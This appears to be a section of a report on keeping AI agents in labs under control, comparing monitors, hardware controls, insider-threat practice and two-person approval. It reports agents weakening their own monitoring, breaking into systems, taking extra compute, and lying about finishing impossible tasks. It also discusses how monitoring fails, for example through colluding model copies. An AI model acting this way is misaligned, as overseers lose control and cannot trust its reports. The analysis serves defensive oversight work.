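A monitor covers only the models connected to it, so it may miss a rogue deployment entirely. Hardware-level controls are more useful in that case, because they can reveal a busy chip that no monitored job accounts for, or withhold model weights from a machine without a monitor. If an agent misuses an approved and monitored service, only the monitor has a real chance of detecting it.

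METR's evidence suggests that the second kind of misuse is currently more likely, since agents mostly overreach to complete an assigned task. A lab that could run only one of the two would therefore do better with monitors today. That could change if models became harder to read, or if agents became skilled enough to set up copies of themselves that no monitor covered.

In OpenAI's October cases, agents could weaken the monitoring because the alerts and the monitor were software they could access. Hardware has the largest advantage over software where it enforces a rule by itself, for example by withholding a key, because no separate program has to read a meter and act on it.

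### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind appears to have published a comparable account of how it tracks and stops jobs on its clusters. Both may still have such a system. Any company that runs large clusters has a scheduler and logs, and a lab may prefer not to tell potential attackers how its controls work.

Anthropic has disclosed more about how it protects weights, mainly in its May 2025 account of egress limits and two-person approval. METR's test inside the company is still the most informative evidence about its internal monitoring. Less is public about Google DeepMind, which had planned but not yet adopted a two-person rule at the time of METR's inspection.

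This makes it impossible to rank the three labs fairly. OpenAI has published the most about stopping internal jobs, but it has also had the most conspicuous public failure, and it published much of this material in response. A lab with better controls and fewer incidents might have had less reason to publish.

### What outsiders have been able to check

Outside investigators have examined some of the conduct that led to OpenAI's new systems, but they have published little about the systems themselves. METR's four-company inspection ended months before OpenAI announced Control Room, and the investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover OpenAI's safeguards. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped OpenAI investigate the July incident as an adviser rather than an independent assessor.

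No outside party appears to have published a test of Control Room. An assessor could easily check its speed by ordering a stop and timing it, but checking its coverage would be much harder. To confirm that every research inference job is connected, the assessor would need a complete list of the engines running on OpenAI's chips from a source other than Control Room. Attestation reports and compute accounting could help supply that list, so they could be useful even in a lab that relies mainly on software.

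OpenAI also has considerable control over the standards it must meet and what the public learns. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses legal requirements such as the EU's AI Act, says that some of the company's internal practices under its separate Preparedness Framework go beyond current law. OpenAI can revise those practices on its own. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions at each stage, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

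When staff disagree about whether to publish an incident, the same group decides. 日本時事新聞 reports that any employee can propose an incident for disclosure, and that the company also searches for cases on its own. This is more open than reporting only what the law requires, though it still covers only incidents that somebody has noticed.

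## What practice against human insiders adds

Banks, governments and technology companies guarded against their own staff long before AI labs gave agents the permissions of employees. Much of what they learned is in the *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, by Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021) of CERT, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University. The guide, now in its seventh edition, draws on more than 3,000 incidents in which a court convicted the insider or found them liable. It therefore leaves out insiders who were never caught and those whose employers dealt with them without going to court.

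*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), from the US standards agency NIST, is a broader catalog of safeguards. A minor release in August 2025 did not change the controls discussed below.

### Five measures and the failures they address

Least privilege means giving people only the access their jobs require. In some of CERT's cases of stolen trade secrets, salespeople had unneeded access to strategic products under development. Access also tends to build up, because people who change roles often keep their old permissions. Gardner and colleagues recommend reviewing permissions at every change of role and at least once a year. An agent may go from fixing a data loader to fine-tuning a model in one afternoon, so a yearly review would be far too infrequent.

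A related NIST control stops software from running with more privileges than the person who launched it. This would address a problem NVIDIA's testers found, in which agents held one user's credentials but took requests from others. But an agent could still use a whole cluster if the person who launched it can.

Separation of duties divides a sensitive process among several people so that nobody can both commit a fraud and hide it. In one of CERT's cases, an employer gave an investment trader with a computer science degree access to the trading system's source code, which the trader used to hide losses of nearly $700 million over several years. An agent that submits jobs and also maintains the program that counts them could hide jobs in much the same way. NIST's guidance, as reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, is that organizations should ensure that the staff who administer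 access do not also administer audits.

Gardner and colleagues warn that employees can easily get around separation of duties if it exists only as a written policy, so they want technical controls to enforce it. Attestation can help enforce it, but someone still has to decide who may edit the list of approved programs, and separation of duties is a rule for making that decision.

Multi-party approval requires more than one person to approve an action. It protects against a bad decision by one person with the right access, or by someone who has taken over that person's account. Collusion can defeat it. In one case collected by CERT, a motor vehicle department clerk and three accomplices issued more than 1,000 fraudulent driver's licenses over five years. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. It also tells organizations to consider the risk of delay when safety depends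 on an immediate response. That risk is a reason for a lab to require two people to release model weights but only one to stop a suspicious job.

Protected logs are meant to stop insiders from changing the record afterward. NIST's options include storing logs on a physically separate system, letting only a few administrators manage them, and requiring two approvals to delete anything. The strictest option is write-once storage, hardware whose contents nobody can overwrite. NIST notes that this protects a record only after it has been written to the storage. If an agent has changed the program that produces the records, the hardware will preserve false records.

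Investigators connect pieces of evidence that look harmless separately. Gardner and colleagues recommend a central system that combines network logs, records from individual machines and information such as building access. They also describe a case of attempted sabotage that was discovered largely by luck. A systems administrator at a company that managed prescription benefits feared a layoff and planted code that would have destroyed data on more than 70 servers. Another administrator found the code while looking into a system error, 14 months after it was created.

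CERT's researchers found that malicious insiders often act within 90 days of leaving, so the guide recommends reviewing at least the previous 90 days of a person's activity when they resign. A lab can similarly review agents' past activity when it discovers a new kind of misconduct in a model. OpenAI did this after the Hugging Face break-in by searching millions of past runs.

### How two cases of insider misuse came to light

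In February 2018, Russian authorities arrested staff at the Federal Nuclear Center in Sarov, a closed city where scientists work on nuclear weapons, over an attempt to mine cryptocurrency on the center's supercomputer. The center's press service described an "unsanctioned attempt" to use its computers for private purposes (Morris 2018, in Fortune, citing the BBC). Morris did not know how many people had been arrested, but Fox Business' *Russian nuke researchers arrested for illicit crypto-mining* reports two arrests.

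The supercomputer was supposed to stay off the internet. The center's security department received an alert when the staff tried to connect it (OFM, *Russian scientists arrested for 'Bitcoin mining plot'*, 2018). A spokeswoman told the news agency Interfax that their activities "were stopped in time" (IBTimes UK, *Russian nuclear engineers arrested for using one of country's largest supercomputers*). The news accounts don't establish whether any mining took place before the alert or whether anyone made money.

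IBTimes UK put the machine's speed at about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations per second. That is roughly the rated speed of a single H100, although the H100's figure is for less precise arithmetic. An agent with a very small quota now has by default roughly the computing speed for which an employee in 2018 needed one of Russia's most powerful computers.

The other case took place inside an AI developer. In October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, confirmed that it had fired an intern who allegedly "maliciously interfered" with its model training (Fortune, 2024). ByteDance then sued the former intern in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). Insurance Journal (2024) described both the lawsuit and the size of the claim as unusual for an intern in China.

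According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance alleged that the intern had tampered with a research project's code in June and July 2024 because of dissatisfaction with how the company allocated resources. The company said official projects and other business operations were unaffected. It also denied rumors that the damage exceeded $10 million or involved a training system with thousands of GPUs, according to Digital Watch's *ByteDance fires intern for disrupting AI training*. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and the 2024 reports were published before any judgment.

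How the intern was caught is less clear than in the Sarov case. Cybersecurity Help's *ByteDance fires intern for allegedly sabotaging internal AI model* attributes the discovery to an internal investigation but doesn't explain what prompted it. It reports that the interference lasted nearly two months, longer than METR's researcher thought an agent could keep up unauthorized activity at Anthropic.

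Accounts of the Sarov and ByteDance cases don't mention abnormal chip readings or missing chip-hours. At Sarov, as with ROME, a network connection led to the discovery. The ByteDance case is closer to sabotage than to unauthorized compute use. If the allegations are true, the chips were running approved jobs, and a count of chip-hours would have matched the records even though the results were worthless.

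Wiblin expects agents to take extra compute mainly because they are short of it, and ByteDance's intern allegedly had a similar motive, anger about how resources were allocated. A lab that watches which projects are running out of compute might therefore get some idea of where to look for misuse, by people or by agents.

### Who must approve access to model weights

Labs apply multi-party approval most visibly to model weights. In 80,000 Hours' May 2026 account, Wiblin gave the position at several companies:

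| Company | Two-person approval for access to weights, May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Required |
| OpenAI | Required |
| Google DeepMind | Planned; unclear whether it had begun |
| Meta, xAI and DeepSeek | None known |

No later public statement appears to confirm that Google DeepMind has introduced the rule or that the companies in the last row have adopted one. A company marked "None known" may have arrangements it has not described publicly.

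The rule is a good defense against one agent that inherits one employee's permissions, because that employee's account cannot release the weights by itself. Wiblin notes that a rogue model would have to convince "someone else or something else" to go along. The "something else" could be another agent, which is a serious weakness if a lab lets agents handle approvals. If two engineers each have an agent that answers routine requests on their behalf, the log would show both engineers' names even though neither had considered the request.

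The rule also helps only against misuse that requires direct access to the weights, so it would not stop cryptocurrency mining or unapproved prompts to an existing service.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five levels of security according to the attackers a lab could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
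| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Leading cyber powers, in their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable cyber powers, in their top-priority operations |

RAND's third security level is the first to cover insiders. RAND's advice includes keeping weights on a small number of monitored systems, letting fewer people access them, running an insider-threat program, and using confidential computing to protect weights while a model runs. Against the most capable attackers, RAND also recommends physical limits on the data leaving the systems that hold the weights, isolated networks, and specialized hardware that lets people use a model without being able to read its weights.

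An AI agent is difficult to place on this scale. It has access similar to that of an insider at the third level, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face found and exploited software flaws in a way most disgruntled employees could not. However, an agent can't bribe a guard or carry a disk out of the building. A lab could meet the third level against human insiders and still have weak protection against its own agents.

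Which level each lab had reached by late 2026 is also hard to determine, because the companies describe individual measures but do not publish audited ratings. Anthropic's May 2025 security standard excluded sophisticated insiders, which suggests it did not fully cover even the third level's insider threat.

Some of the hardware these levels call for is already on sale. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists products with trusted execution environments from AMD, Intel, IBM and the large cloud companies. It also says that AICert, Mithril Security's tool for tracing how a model was trained, was still under development in August 2025 and not ready for production.

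### How far an agent resembles an employee

Official guidance on insiders has only begun to consider AI agents. In September 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, updated its insider-threat guide for the first time since 2020. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive people. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) notes that the guide does not cover the risk from AI systems that work inside an organization. NIST has a project to adapt its controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents. These versions may cover model weights, among other components.

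#### What a lab can do with an agent

An agent is easier to supervise than an employee in several ways. Gardner and colleagues advise employers to consult lawyers before monitoring staff and to make sure that administrators still feel trusted. A lab can record every command an agent runs without worrying about the agent's privacy or morale. It can pause an agent at any moment, while suspending an employee on weak evidence is unfair and may lead to a lawsuit. It can also restart a copy of the agent from an earlier point to investigate what led to a decision, which is impossible with a person.

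Testing is probably the largest advantage. An employer can't put a job candidate through the same temptation hundreds of times, and a background check doesn't measure how often someone lies. A lab can run such tests on a model before giving it any permissions. Wiblin cites a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29 percent of attempts, compared with 7 percent for the model before it.

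A company replaces its staff gradually, so its overall honesty is unlikely to change much in a week. But when a lab upgrades the model behind its agents, all of them change at once. Going by the same figures, the new model may lie four times as often on impossible tasks, so the lab has to retest its safeguards with each new model, even if they worked well with the old one.

#### Copies that make the same mistake

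Two-person rules work partly because people differ. Gardner and colleagues argue that employees are less likely to act maliciously if they must first recruit a colleague, who might refuse or report them. Two copies of one model, however, may reason the same way and accept the same bad argument.

The effect on a review can be large. Suppose each reviewer wrongly approves 10 percent of harmful requests. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both approve one is:

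0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1 percent

If the reviewers are copies that always make the same mistakes, a second review leaves the chance at 10 percent. With copies of a real model, the chance would probably be somewhere in between, because the copies may see different information and their output is partly random.

Wiblin raises a similar concern about model monitors, since AI companies generally use their own models to watch their own models. A lab can test such a monitor by showing it invented examples of misconduct and counting how many it flags. Any it misses reveal a problem, and a high catch rate is some evidence that the monitor would catch real cases too. In May 2026 Wiblin reported that companies were not yet testing monitors this way at scale, because most did not consider collusion between models a problem.

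Hardware-level controls are useful here because they fail in different ways from a model. A key service that compares two measurements can have flaws, but arguments can't make it accept the wrong measurement.

#### Speed and deterrence

Many measures against human insiders depend on misconduct taking time. An employee who plans to steal data may spend weeks on it, and colleagues may notice a change in behavior. An agent can take hundreds of actions while a reviewer reads the first alert. Complete logs help the investigation afterward, but they don't speed up the reviewer's reading. Automated stop systems reduce the delay only after an alarm.

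Punishment is also much less useful against agents. The Sarov staff faced a criminal case, ByteDance's intern faced a large lawsuit, and a court sentenced the administrator at the prescription-benefit company to 30 months in prison. Such penalties didn't prevent those cases, but they presumably discourage many other people. An agent has no career or savings to lose. A lab can retrain or withdraw a model, but it would be unwise to assume that this prospect restrains the model as fear of prison restrains a person.

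The employee who starts an agent can still be deterred, and holding that person responsible gives them a reason to limit what the agent may do. This seems fair if the employee gave the agent careless instructions or far more access than it needed, but less fair if the agent did something nobody could reasonably have expected.

#### Working out who acted

Holding anyone responsible requires knowing who did what. NIST's control on non-repudiation, which means keeping people from credibly denying their actions, calls for "irrefutable evidence" that a person, or a process acting for that person, performed an action. If an agent logs in as an employee, the employee could be blamed for a job the agent ran, or could run a forbidden job and blame the agent.

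This also weakens some established ways of detecting misuse. Gardner and colleagues suggest comparing building-access records with computer logins. If someone appears to be logged in at a workstation but never entered the building, another person may be using the account. At an AI lab, though, an account may submit jobs while its owner is asleep simply because the owner left an agent running.

Security executives who commented on CISA's guide described the same difficulty. Rex Booth of the identity-security company SailPoint told SecureWorld that when someone or something uses legitimate credentials, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a stolen account. Morey Haber of BeyondTrust recommended applying least privilege to agents and granting them access only when they need it. Both companies sell access-management products and so have a commercial interest in this advice, but it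 agrees with CERT's and NIST's.

Separate accounts for agents would solve much of the problem in the logs. For the most sensitive actions, a lab can also require a person to be present. Gardner and colleagues recommend that administrators use multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. If that proof comes from a physical device that a person has to touch, an agent can't supply it alone. This simple hardware-level control establishes only that a person touched the device, and a busy engineer may do so without reading the request.

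### Internal usage policies and the cost of tighter access

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) proposed rules for how companies use their most advanced models internally. Most of its authors worked at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior. They had reviewed how other industries handle dangerous products, including biological agents, toxins and new pesticides, before release, and repeatedly found limits on internal access.

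The proposed internal usage policies would set out who may use a highly advanced model and under what conditions. Access would be tiered by need and possibly by security clearance. An Internal Deployment Team would help enforce the policies through technical monitoring and human review, and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would supervise deployment decisions. Companies would also test models for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals their developers don't share, before any internal use.

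OpenAI's review before internal deployment, introduced more than a year later, resembles part of this proposal. Tiers would also reduce the number of accounts whose permissions a powerful agent could inherit. Tiers alone would not be enough, because the researchers with the best case for using the strongest model often have the largest compute quotas. A lab would also have to limit the agent's permissions separately from its user's.

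The main objection is that this slows research. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that separating duties requires more staff and that very detailed restrictions can interfere with an organization's work. Wiblin reports that most people who use agents at technology companies give the agents all their own permissions and let them act without asking, because the agents get more done that way. AI companies may be more careful, but their researchers have the same incentive.

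The burden of two-person approval depends heavily on which actions require it. The 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier example ran about 310 jobs a day. If two people each spent five minutes on every job, approvals would take about 52 hours of staff time a day, and many experiments would start late because an approver was away. If the lab required two approvals only for direct access to weights, and received ten such requests a day, approvals would take under two hours of staff time a day.

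Neither CERT's guide nor *AI Behind Closed Doors* measures how much an AI lab slows down when it tightens access, and the labs have not published a measurement. The estimate above may explain why they have started by tightening access to model weights. It also means that a small job within an employee's quota will usually go ahead without a second person's approval.
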